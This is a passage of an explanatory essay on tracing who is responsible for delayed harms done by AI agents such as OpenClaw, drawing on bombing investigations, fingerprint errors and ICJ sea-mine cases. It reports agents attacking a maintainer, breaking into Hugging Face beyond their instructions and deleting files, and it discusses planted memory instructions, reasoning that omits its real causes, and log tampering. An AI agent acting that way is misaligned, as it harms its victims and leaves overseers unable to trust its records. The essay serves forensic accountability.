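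The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator claimed not to know when it had appeared. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, so Shambaugh considered that the operator might have written a combative personality or that the agent might have drifted into one. The transcripts might have settled this, because they record changes that an agent makes to a file with its own tools but not changes that a person makes directly. If a complete set of transcripts showed no edit adding the line, the operator would more likely have written it.

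The same method could help identify planted instructions. OpenClaw now labels each piece of indexed memory by origin, such as the owner, the agent or an untrusted source. After the agent reads material from the internet, OpenClaw also marks what the agent writes for the rest of that turn. If the memory behind the deletion carried the untrusted label, the operator's claim that someone else had planted it would be more believable. The label would not prove the claim, because a tool with access to the memory files can still write to them directly.

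### What the agent wrote about its reasons

In the Hugging Face case, reviewers learned why the agents had attacked by reading the reasoning they had written down. OpenClaw also saves its reasoning, and the reasoning from 30 May might mention the scheduled task, a memory or something the owner had said. Gruber and Hilgert regard this as a new kind of evidence, since conventional software does not write down its reasons.

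OpenClaw can save only as much of a model's reasoning as the provider sends it. Providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini typically return a summary, sometimes with an encrypted version of the full reasoning that an investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert still found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detailed and useful.

Even the full text might mislead, because models in experiments often failed to mention cues that had shaped their answers. An agent influenced by a planted web page could write a plausible explanation that leaves the page out. In a cruder example, MJ Rathbun commented after the attack that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice. Shambaugh sensibly put little weight on the comment.

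Recorded reasoning is most useful when it points to something investigators can check. If the agent wrote on 30 May that its owner had requested the deletion on 1 March, and the transcript for 1 March contains the request, the two records support each other. If the March transcript is missing, the agent's statement is a lead, but by itself it would be weak evidence that the owner made the request.

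Investigators also should not assume that the operator knew what was in the agent's reasoning. With some models, OpenClaw sends the operator only the final reply, without the reasoning or the commands. The disk may then contain a clear warning, which the operator never saw, of what the agent was about to do.

### The same request, different traces

When Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical requests under conditions as fixed as they could make them, the agent did not always leave the same records. Asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file of items it checks periodically. They give three reasons. Language models generate responses partly at random. The material that OpenClaw assembles for the model, including memories and files, differs slightly between runs. Outside services may also respond differently.

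An investigator who finds no scheduled task therefore cannot conclude that nobody asked for a delayed act, because the instruction may be in the other file. If someone repeats the request of 1 March and the agent does something else, that does not clear the operator either. Rerunning the episode with and without a suspected cause can still help, but it would take many runs of each kind and would show only a difference in how often the harm occurs. Even those runs would only approximate the original conditions, because OpenClaw does not permanently store all of the model's input.

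This unpredictability affects only some of the evidence. Configuration files, stored credentials and the folder layout were the same each time, while the model's reasoning, its choice of tools and the memories it wrote varied. Records that identify accounts are therefore more dependable than records that might explain the agent's behaviour.

### When two records disagree

The operator owns the computer and can edit almost anything on it. But OpenClaw records some events in more than one place, and someone who alters one record may overlook another. Gruber and Hilgert give the example of a command that appears in the runtime log but not in the conversation transcript, which suggests that someone tampered with the transcript. They wrote a program that searches for such mismatches.

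The runtime log lasts only about a day, so investigators who copied the disk on 2 June would probably be too late to make this comparison for 30 May, let alone 1 March. They could instead compare the transcripts with the run history, which is kept longer, or use the audit ledger, which would still cover 30 May for another four weeks.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. If the ledger lists a command whose session is missing, someone may have removed the session, or OpenClaw may have deleted it on schedule. A transcript entry with no match in the ledger is even weaker evidence of tampering, because the ledger can lose entries when the program crashes or falls behind. OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing". The most suspicious finding would be a surviving transcript missing a single command, because routine clean-up should not remove one command from the middle of a conversation.

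Agreement between the two records is weaker evidence than disagreement, because an operator who knows the software well could alter both to match. Preventing that would require a tamper-evident log, one that reveals later changes, with at least part of it outside the operator's control.

### Finding the computer

This evidence is useful only to someone who has the computer, and nobody investigating MJ Rathbun had it. The operator said the agent had run on an isolated virtual machine and used its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data separate. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. The credentials on the machine would have identified those providers, but an investigator starting from the blog post would first have had to get GitHub or one of the providers to disclose who was behind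 an account.

Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The agent then stopped posting on GitHub. If the operator also deleted the virtual machine and kept no copy, the transcripts that could have shown who wanted the attack are gone.

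## Bombs left behind: Brighton in 1984 and the roadside bombs of Iraq

Police investigated delayed harms long before AI agents existed. Someone who plants a time bomb can be far away when it goes off, so knowing where suspects were then helps little. Detectives need a trace from the day someone built or planted the bomb, and a separate record that connects the trace to a name.

At 2.54 a.m. on 12 October 1984 a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and much of her cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party conference. It killed five people and injured more than thirty, but Thatcher was unhurt. The Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, was responsible. According to The Journal's *30 years ago tonight, the IRA tried to murder Margaret Thatcher* (2014), the bomb was under the bath in room 629 and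 its timer was set for 24 days. So someone had planted it on about 18 September, roughly three weeks before the conference began.

### The guest in room 629

Because of the long delay, the people in the hotel that night were the wrong people to suspect, so detectives went back through registration cards from the previous weeks and tried to trace each guest. They could not find a man who had signed in as Roy Walsh in mid-September and given an address in south-east London. The Guardian's *Strange case of ‘Roy Walsh’, the bomber who tried to kill Thatcher* recounts that a televised appeal reached a real Roy Walsh, but he was in Wandsworth prison, which ruled him out.

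The hotel kept its registration cards for its own purposes and still had them when the bomb exploded. If it had thrown them away after two weeks, the police would have known the room number but had no record of the guest. An agent's logs also have to be kept long enough to cover both the delay before the harm and the time investigators take to ask for them.

The guest had tried to fill in the card without touching it, according to The New World's *We only have to be lucky once*, but he left a palm print. The New Statesman (2023) reports that David Tadd, a fingerprint expert, used newly developed chemical methods to bring out the print. He eventually matched it to one that police in Norwich had taken many years earlier from Patrick Magee, who grew up there and later joined the IRA. Detectives also sifted almost 900 tonnes of rubble by hand and consulted about 50,000 files of witness statements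 and information on 2,000 suspected IRA members.

The print showed that Magee had handled the card, but not that he had handled the bomb, and other guests and hotel staff could have entered the room over 24 days. The false name and the dates of his stay strengthen the link to the bomb, because an ordinary guest has little reason to invent a name and the dates fit the timer. In June 1985 police arrested Magee in a Glasgow flat with four other IRA members who were planning more bombings in England. A court convicted him and gave him eight life sentences, seven for Brighton, and the judge recommended that he serve at least 35 years.

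Magee left prison in 1999 under the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland. The next year he told an Irish newspaper that he had carried out the bombing, but he did not accept that he had left the print. If it was his, he said, he had not put it there. He had tried hard to leave no prints, so he may believe that he succeeded. Or someone may have planted the evidence against him even though he was guilty. His confession doesn't rule that out, because it confirms that he carried out the bombing but not how the police found him.

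Police sometimes find a trace before they can identify the person who left it. After an IRA lorry bomb killed two people in London's Docklands in 1996, detectives had prints from an unknown man whom they called "Triple Thumb Print Man". The Independent reported the prosecution's account that police in Northern Ireland arrested a labourer 14 months after the blast and his thumb print matched. The match was possible only because the police had kept the earlier prints on file.

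### Boxes from Iraq

In Iraq after 2003, American forces faced thousands of improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that insurgents usually hid in or beside roads. The bomb makers were seldom there when the bombs exploded. Soldiers took recovered parts to the Combined Explosive Exploitation Cell, a military laboratory in Baghdad that sorted and examined them. The laboratory sent evidence to the Terrorist Explosive Device Analytical Center (TEDAC), which the FBI opened in 2003.

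Popular Science's *To Catch A Bomb-Maker* follows a device through TEDAC. Technicians photograph it inside and out, at high enough resolution to read the markings on small components. Specialists check some devices for microscopic marks left by particular tools. Engineers record how the maker assembled the device, since people who do fiddly work by hand tend to repeat their methods. Other specialists look for fingerprints and DNA. The results go into a database, along with where soldiers found the device, so that analysts can look for similar ones.

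Similarities in how bombs are built usually point to a group rather than an individual. Greg Carl, then TEDAC's director, told the magazine that analysts might be unable to name the person who built a device but could connect it to a particular bomb factory. A maker can also teach a method to apprentices, who then build similar bombs. Fingerprints and DNA can identify an individual, but matches were rare. By the summer of 2012, TEDAC had processed about 80,000 submissions and found fingerprint or DNA matches on a few dozen, fewer than one in a thousand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terrorist trial casts light on FBI lab that studies IEDs* (2013). Popular Science gives a figure of more than 2,700 suspects for 2015, but analysts had tied these people only to "possible terrorist activities", a far looser connection than a match.

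Waad Alwan was one of the few. He moved to Kentucky as an Iraqi refugee in April 2009, and that September the FBI received a tip that he belonged to Al-Qaeda in Iraq. An informant befriended him and recorded him boasting about the bombs he had built and the American soldiers he had attacked. Agents could not tell whether this was true, so in 2010 they asked TEDAC to search for his fingerprints, which they had from his refugee card.

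Most of TEDAC's stock had not been fully examined, so analysts could not just run a search. They first used what the FBI knew of Alwan's movements between 2004 and 2006 to choose 170 boxes of evidence from about 1,300 incidents. Alwan then drew bombs for the informant, which helped the analysts see what to look for, and FBI intelligence staff told them to focus on the area around the town of Baiji. In January 2011 the analysts found two of his fingerprints on part of an unexploded bomb that soldiers had recovered near Baiji on 1 September 2005.

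TEDAC had received that part in late 2005. An anonymous official told the Los Angeles Times that it had seemed of limited value compared with everything else coming in. So while American officials were vetting Alwan's refugee application, TEDAC had his fingerprints on a bomb part without knowing it.

The recordings alone might have been empty boasting, and the prints alone might have come from someone who touched an object without knowing what it was for, but it is hard to explain both away at once. Alwan pleaded guilty to all 23 charges. He received 40 years instead of life because he had cooperated with investigators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Iraqi Terrorists Living in Kentucky Sentenced for Terrorist Activities*. His accomplice in Kentucky, Mohanad Hammadi, admitted to taking part in 10 or 11 IED attacks in Iraq and received a life sentence.

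### Anis Sardar and the fourth bomb

Alwan's fingerprints were on a bomb that had hurt nobody. Prosecutors in London had a harder case to prove against Anis Sardar, a taxi driver. They charged him with murder, but his fingerprints were not on the bomb that killed the victim.

On 27 September 2007 a bomb exploded under an American armoured vehicle near Baghdad and killed Sergeant First Class Randy Johnson. Soldiers recovered three similar bombs, unexploded, from the same sector that year. Anis Sardar flew home to Britain that November. Officers questioned him at Heathrow Airport and took his fingerprints, but did not arrest him. According to BBC News' *Anis Sardar trial*, scientists matched his fingerprints in early 2014 to prints on adhesive tape from two of the bombs. The fingerprints of another man, Sajjad Adnan, were on all four bombs, including the one that killed Johnson. American forces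 had once briefly detained Adnan, but nobody knew where he was by the time of Sardar's trial.

The prosecution therefore had to connect Sardar to the fatal bomb through the others, and it argued in part that the four were unusual. The trial judge, Globe (2015), in *R v Anis Sardar*, summarised evidence from two leaders of the American bomb disposal team. One had dealt with about 120 IEDs and remembered three or four built this way. The other had dealt with 325 and had seen between six and twelve. The design thus made up roughly 2% to 4% of the bombs they saw, and these four had all been in a small area.

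The chance that the same people built all four bombs depends on how many groups were using the design, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it was 96% or better. If only one group was using it, the similarity is nearly conclusive, but if five were, it leaves five candidates. The second officer remembered at least six such bombs and the case concerned four, so either the same group had made more or someone else was building them too.

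Adnan's prints were better evidence because they connected the four bombs without relying on the design. Sardar's prints were on two of the bombs, which connected him to Adnan, but he might have helped with only those two. He told the jury that he had spent one afternoon helping a group of men by wrapping tape around components. Unidentified prints on the bombs showed that other people had handled them too. The jury disbelieved Sardar and convicted him of murder on the basis of joint enterprise, the English doctrine under which people who take part in a crime together can each be guilty of it. He received a life sentence with a minimum of 38 years.

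Much of the trial was about purpose. Sardar admitted helping to make bombs, but said they were to protect Sunni villages from Shia militias. As BBC News' *Iraq bomber trial* explains, this amounted to a claim of self-defence, which fingerprints could not disprove. Globe rejected it partly because there were only a few bombs, and they were not on the militias' approach routes but in the middle of a sector that Americans patrolled day and night. He also relied on anti-American material that Sardar had brought home on CDs, and on Sardar's failure to tell even his wife about what he claimed was humanitarian work.

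In each of these cases the match had to wait for a different reason.

| Person | Trace | Record with a name | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magee | Hotel card, September 1984 | Norwich police, many years earlier | Within months of the bombing |
| Alwan | Bomb recovered in September 2005 | Refugee records, by April 2009 | January 2011 |
| Sardar | Bombs recovered in 2007 | Heathrow Airport, November 2007 | Early 2014 |

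The police had to find Magee's print, whereas the authorities held both the bombs and the named fingerprints of Alwan and Sardar for years before anyone matched the two. Popular Science reports that the Alwan case prompted TEDAC to clear its backlog, and that by 2015 no device waited more than 150 days for analysis.

### Brandon Mayfield and the error rates

All of this assumes that examiners are right when they declare a match, and in 2004 the FBI's were wrong. On 11 March bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid, and Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a plastic bag connected with the attack. On 19 March the FBI identified it as the print of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Spanish police reported on 13 April that they had found no match. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him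 without charge. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went home the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI apologised.

The Office of the Inspector General at the US Department of Justice (DOJ) investigated the case and published the chronology in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Its chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* begins with a coincidence, the unusual similarity between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints. The FBI had marked 15 features that the print from Madrid seemed to share with Mayfield's, and ten of them were also broadly consistent with Daoud's finger. The investigators found no earlier report of two people's prints sharing more than eight or nine such features in sequence.

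But the way the FBI found Mayfield made bad luck more likely. It had searched a database of fingerprints from more than 47 million people. Such a search returns the prints most like the one submitted, so if the person who left that print is not in the database, the examiner receives the prints of innocent people that are easiest to mistake for it. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a professional certification board told the investigators that he had encountered 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in that time, and that all but one had started with a computer search.

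The examiners then compounded the error by reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print to the Madrid one. Five of the 15 features had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the investigators concluded that examiners had read them into blurred or ambiguous parts of the Madrid print after seeing Mayfield's. Three FBI examiners and an expert appointed by the court agreed on the identification, but the later examiners knew what the first had concluded, so their agreement was weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been. A panel of outside experts convened by the FBI thought this knowledge had tainted the FBI's checks, and recommended that second examiners work without knowing the earlier result.

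Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The first examiners did not know this when they made the match, but learning it later seems to have made them less willing to doubt the match. ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* quotes the Inspector General's finding that one examiner admitted the laboratory might have been more sceptical about someone without those characteristics.

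Researchers have since measured how often examiners make mistakes by testing them on pairs of prints whose true sources the researchers know. The most relevant study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), used pairs that came from searches of the FBI's current database. The 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses. They wrongly declared a match 0.2% of the time when the prints came from different people (the false-positive rate), and wrongly ruled out a match 4.2% of the time when the prints came from the same finger (the false-negative rate). One examiner made most of the false identifications, so the average false-positive rate is not typical of individual examiners.

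Palm prints seem harder to compare. *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons* (Eldridge, De Donno and Champod, 2021) describes a similar experiment on them. The error rates were 0.7% for false positives and 9.5% for false negatives, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the share of declared matches that are correct depends on how often the true source is among the candidates. Suppose examiners look at 1,000 candidates from database searches, and 500 of them are the source of the print. In the 2025 study examiners identified 62.6% of true matches, so they would make about 313 correct identifications and one false one. If the true source is usually missing from the database, and only 10 of the 1,000 candidates are genuine, examiners with the same accuracy would make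 about six correct identifications and two false ones. Roughly a quarter of the people they named would be innocent.

This is why Alwan's match was safer than Mayfield's. The FBI already suspected Alwan for other reasons and was looking for one man's fingerprints on bombs from places where he had lived, whereas the print was its only reason to suspect Mayfield. An independent second opinion also helps. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, no two examiners made the same false identification.

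When examiners find no match, that is also weak evidence that a suspect did not handle the bomb. In the same study, more than a third of true matches did not lead to an identification, mostly because the examiner found the comparison inconclusive or the print too poor to use. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre, describes a test in which there were no false positives, but examiners reported no match for 41% of the prints although the true source was on file. Most of those prints were of poor quality.

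### How bombers hide, and how investigators respond

Bombers know that investigators will examine what they leave behind, so the simplest precaution is to avoid leaving traces, as Magee tried to do at the reception desk. But he had to be careful with everything he touched, and the police needed only one lapse. He also could not know which chemical methods the police would have later. Investigators can also examine hotel cards, vehicles, tickets and rented rooms, where people tend to be less careful than they are with the bomb itself.

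The explosion destroys some evidence, but less than one might expect. Adnan's prints survived on the bomb that killed Johnson. A group that plants many bombs will also have some that fail or are discovered, and Alwan's prints came from a bomb that never went off.

Another precaution is to use parts that anyone can buy, so that tracing them leads to thousands of customers. Ahmed Alahmedalabdaloklah, a Syrian who called himself Oklah, used the wide availability of parts as a defence at his trial in Arizona. An American appeal judge, Christen (2023), describes the case in *USA v. Alahmedalabdaloklah*. In 2006 soldiers raided a workshop in Baghdad and found electronic components with Oklah's fingerprints on them. His lawyers called witnesses who said that such components were sold in Baghdad's markets, and argued that he ran a legitimate electronics business. Prosecutors responded by pointing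 to items found around the components that could make them look less innocent: a finished bomb switch and a document about detonating bombs, both with his prints, and identity papers with his photograph.

The defence also attacked the chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence from collection onward. An expert called the soldiers' collection haphazard and said that nobody could be sure the items had come from that workshop. This was a fair point, since soldiers in a war have more urgent concerns than paperwork, but the jury convicted Oklah on four of six charges.

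Oklah's case also shows how far a bomb's maker can be from the person who plants it. He moved to China in 2006, and prosecutors said he went on sending components to insurgents in Iraq. A supplier that far away never goes near an explosion and may not know where or when one will happen. Fingerprints could connect him to the components, but prosecutors needed emails and the testimony of two men linked to the insurgents to show what he thought the components were for. Even with that evidence, the jury acquitted him of conspiring to murder Americans, though it convicted him of conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction, a category that includes bombs in American law. The appeal court later upheld two of his four convictions and reversed the other two because the law had changed.

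Without evidence of that kind, a print on a component can mislead. In 1987 an English court convicted Danny McNamee, an electronic engineer, of conspiring to cause explosions, largely because his fingerprints were on circuits and other items from IRA bombs and arms caches. The prints were his, but he said he might have handled the items innocently in an earlier job. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1998, after it emerged that the prosecution had not told the defence about more prominent prints, from a known bomb-maker, on the same kind of circuit.

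### From bombs to agents

Investigators can trace an agent's delayed harm much as the police traced the Brighton bomb. They first work out when someone set the agent its task, then look for records from that date, such as the opening of an account, a payment or a login. The best records are ones that another business made for its own reasons, like the hotel card, and that the suspect cannot edit, unlike the transcripts on the suspect's own computer.

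The Iraq cases support keeping evidence that nobody yet understands. More than six years passed between the bomb that killed Johnson and the match with Sardar. A model provider that deletes its logs after 180 days could not help with such an investigation unless someone had asked it to preserve the right ones. Records also need to be searchable, as the box with Alwan's fingerprints shows.

Investigators can also link incidents involving AI agents. An operator who runs ten harmful agents and is careless with one may expose all ten if investigators can show that the agents are connected.

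If a provider searches millions of accounts for text resembling an attacker's instructions, it will find innocent customers who wrote something similar, just as the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield after searching its fingerprint database. The closest match is only a lead, and someone who doesn't know which account is under suspicion should check it. Researchers have measured error rates for fingerprint examiners. To do the same for people who trace agents, they would have to test those investigators on incidents whose operators the researchers already know.

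Other parts of the method don't work for AI agents. Magee gave a false name, but his fingerprints still identified him. The nearest equivalent in software is a password or a cryptographic key, but anyone who has one can use it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen ones. Someone also has to carry or send a bomb to its target, as with a sea mine, but an agent's operator need never have been near the victim.

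The argument from similar devices is weakened most when the device is a program. It worked against Sardar because building those bombs took skill and few people built them that way. But anyone who obtains a copy of a program has exactly what its author had, so two attacks with the same rare tool may come from people with no connection except a download. That could happen with the attack tools that OpenAI's agents left in public repositories.

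Human programmers have coding habits, although others can imitate them, as happened with Olympic Destroyer, the malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics. When an agent writes the code, the habits may come mostly from the model, which many other customers also use. Finding the same style in two attacks might show only that both operators used the same model.

Perfect copying does help investigators in one way. If an operator deletes a script, an identical copy may survive in a backup, on the victim's computer or with the model provider, whereas the police could not have replaced the registration card from the Grand Hotel if they had lost it.

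## Sea mines before the International Court of Justice

A sea mine does its damage after whoever laid it has gone. Governments lay most mines, so the victim usually wants to hold a state responsible rather than an individual. Two judgments of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, show how much proof this can require.

### Albania and the Corfu Channel, 1946

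On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north through the strait between the Greek island of Corfu and Albania. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine, and the destroyer Volage struck another while towing the Saumarez. The explosions killed 44 British sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines of the German GY type in the same place.

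Britain first had to show that the ships had hit mines from that field. Albania suggested they had hit stray floating mines, or that someone had laid the field after 22 October. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) rejects both explanations. The Court's experts said the damage ruled out floating mines and matched moored ones like those in the field. The British navy had also swept the channel in 1944 and checked it in early 1945, so two similar mines were very unlikely to have been left over from the war.

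The Court could not establish who had laid the mines. Britain hardly pursued its claim that Albania had laid them itself, since Albania had no navy. It argued instead that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships, which left port about 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court held that such a serious charge against a state required more certainty. Kovacic's testimony did not prove where the mines went, and the Court was not satisfied that Yugoslavia owned any GY mines. It also refused to infer a joint crime from the alliance between Yugoslavia and Albania.

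### Why the Court accepted inference

Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court would not assume this just because the mines were in Albanian waters. A state's control of its territory does not by itself make it responsible for what happens there or shift the burden of proof to it. But that control often prevents the victim from collecting direct evidence, so the Court allowed such a victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

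The Court was flexible about the kind of evidence Britain could use, but it required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Its coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, and in October its lookout posts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the minesweeping, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, although laying mines there without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also opened no investigation into the explosions, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry.

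The other evidence concerned what the lookouts could have seen or heard. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the experts estimated that laying the field took at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, they tested visibility from one of the lookout posts, using a small motor ship with its lights out. They could hear its engine from 1,800 metres away and see the ship from up to about 1,900 metres. They concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying.

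Albania's silence afterwards is the weaker evidence, because a government that learned of the mines only in November might also have kept quiet to protect an ally. The visibility test is stronger because it addresses whether Albania could have seen the mines being laid. The test matters only if someone was keeping watch, and Albania's own orders and gunfire supported that. The Court could also run the test more than two years later because the coast had not changed, whereas the model behind an AI agent may be retired by then.

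Albania was responsible for its own failure to warn shipping. Lookouts reported the British ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion. So even if someone had laid the mines only the night before, Albania had time to warn the ships. The Court held that Albania owed Britain compensation.

The Court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the mines without permission, yet it used the evidence from the sweep. A court might likewise use logs that a government copied by breaking into a foreign server, even if it ruled the break-in unlawful, but a single judgment from 1949 is weak support for expecting this.

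### Serial numbers in the Persian Gulf

On 14 April 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American warship USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, injuring ten sailors. Four days later American forces attacked two Iranian oil installations and destroyed two Iranian frigates. The United States told the UN Security Council that it was acting in self-defence and had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had recently manufactured the mines.

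Iran sued over the oil installations. The International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* (2003) puts the burden of proof on the United States, which had to show that it was the victim of an armed attack by Iran. Iran suggested that Iraq might have laid the mine, but did not have to prove it. The American case depended on a chain of inferences:

1. Belgian, Dutch and American forces found moored mines near the explosion, with serial numbers that matched other Iranian mines. The closest match was with mines aboard the Iran Ajr, an Iranian ship that American forces had boarded in 1987.
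2. The mines near the explosion therefore came from Iran's stock.
3. The mine that hit the Roberts belonged to the same group.
4. Iran had laid that group.
5. Laying it amounted to an armed attack on the United States.

The Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", without identifying the step that failed. It pointed out that both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, so proof that Iran had laid others did not settle who had laid this one. That mainly affects the third and fourth steps. The serial numbers came from neighbouring mines, and even a number from the mine that exploded would have shown only whose stock it came from, not who laid it.

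In *Corfu Channel* the Court had accepted the equivalent of the third step because the earlier sweeps and the type of damage left no plausible alternative, but in the Gulf there was an obvious one. Still, the decision seems strict. Several Iranian mines near the explosion make it more likely than not that the Roberts hit an Iranian mine, and the Court never specified how convincing the evidence had to be. It may have wanted stronger evidence because the United States had already used force based on what it had. The United States also could not ask for the leniency shown to Britain, since the mine was in international waters, which Iran did not control.

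The fifth step would have been difficult too. The Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence. But it found no proof that the mine the tanker Bridgeton hit in 1987 was laid specifically to harm American ships. A mine explodes under whichever ship comes along. An agent triggered by a condition creates the same difficulty unless its code or instructions identify the intended victim.

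The case also concerned a missile that hit the tanker Sea Isle City in October 1987. The United States had recovered no fragments of the missile. A Kuwaiti officer described seeing a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version did not mention the direction of flight. Shipping and defence publications had blamed Iran, but the Court did not know their sources. It warned that widespread reports may all derive from a single source, in which case they are no stronger as evidence than that source. The same caution applies to reports of cyberattacks, because many articles may repeat one company's findings.

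### Doing, controlling and allowing

The usual rules for attributing conduct to a state come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules largely reflect customary law, the binding law that arises from states' general practice. It distinguishes legal attribution from technical attribution, which establishes where an operation came from, and from political attribution, such as publicly blaming a government for a cyberattack.

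A state acts through its organs, including its army and intelligence services, and is responsible for what they do in an official capacity, even if they disobey orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. The state is not responsible if an official breaks into computers purely for private gain.

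A state is also responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly, requiring the state to have "effective control" of the particular operation. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court found that American money, training and intelligence for Nicaraguan rebels did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the rebels could have committed them without American control.

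A state that knowingly allows harm is responsible only for its own failure to prevent it or give warning, as Albania was. The victim does not have to identify the attacker, but it cannot treat the attack as the state's own. If the Roberts had hit an Iraqi mine that Iran merely knew about, that would not have been an Iranian attack.

### A program launched in March

Suppose someone launches an autonomous program from a server in country A in March. It spreads, waits, and shuts down a hospital network in country B in September.

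Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that an unintended strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of the state whose forces used it. On this view, the strike on the hospital is an act of country A even if its army launched the program against a military target and the program selected the hospital by itself. Gaeta is replying to another lawyer, Boutin, who thinks that when nobody can intervene after launch, the link between human conduct and the harm is too weak for the ordinary rule. Boutin would still hold the state responsible, but by treating the weapon as being under the state's direction and control.

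Gaeta answers that the ordinary rule does not require a causal link, only that the people who deployed the weapon were performing a function of the state. She also finds Boutin's position inconsistent. Boutin accepts the commanders' decision to use a weapon as a sufficient link when an operator can override it, and it is unclear why the same decision would not be enough when nobody can. Gaeta's view seems right, and it simplifies the investigation, because Country B has to prove who launched the program in March but not why it chose a hospital in September.

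Under the 2001 articles, intent matters only if the rule in question requires it. If it does, an unplanned attack on a hospital may not violate the rule, even though the attack counts as the state's act. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) therefore describe the law too broadly when they write that attribution depends on "identifiable human intent", which autonomous cyber defences unsettle.

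Suppose that country A hired a company to build and launch the program. In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), Samuli Haataja argues that a state can exercise control in advance. If country A had effective control of the company when the company programmed and launched the program, country A would be responsible even if the program then ran for months without human contact. It would also be responsible if the program spread to a third country by mistake while pursuing its assigned goal, but not if the company secretly added a ransom demand to make money for itself.

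According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide by legal experts that Haataja cites, a state does not control a group's attacks merely by giving it malicious software. Proof that the code came from country A's arsenal would therefore have the same weakness as the serial numbers in the Gulf, and it would be weaker still if the code had leaked.

Haataja also claims that software cannot act outside its instructions, because it cannot act contrary to its programming. That fits an agent built on a language model less well than it fits Stuxnet, whose developers had determined its behaviour in advance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond OpenAI's instructions, although their programming made this possible. A state could argue that a contractor's agent had gone far beyond its mission. The argument would be weak if the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal, and stronger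 if a web page planted by a stranger had given it a new one. Investigators would need the original instructions and a record of what the agent read later to tell which had happened.

Finally, suppose nobody can identify who launched the program. Country B could try the argument that succeeded against Albania, that the government must have known, but its evidence would be much weaker. The minelayers spent hours within sight of a guarded coast, whereas someone can upload a program to a rented server in seconds over an encrypted connection. Few governments watch private servers as closely as Albania watched its channel. The argument would be more convincing if country A monitored that network closely, or if another government had warned it about the server.

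Delay might even help country B. If country A learned of the program in June, it had three months to warn the hospital, far longer than the two hours Albania had. It would not matter that country A had missed the launch. But it would be hard to prove what country A knew and when, especially if the program had already left its territory.

An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, goes further, suggesting that states arguably have a duty to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. Country A could then be at fault for not taking reasonable precautions, even if it had never heard of the program. How much care the duty would require is unsettled.

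Country B can at least ask Country A for an explanation. In *Corfu Channel* the Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and cannot reply only that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it may also have to describe how it used the means it had to investigate. Country A could be expected to ask the server company for its records, but by September the company may have deleted those from March.

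## Employees who planted destructive code to run later

A logic bomb is code that someone hides in a computer system to do damage later, on a set date or when a particular event occurs. It is the closest older parallel to an AI agent left with harmful instructions, such as a scheduled task to delete a client's files. An expert who recovers a logic bomb's code can work out what it was meant to do and when, but may not be able to tell this from an agent's instructions.

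### Roger Duronio and UBS PaineWebber

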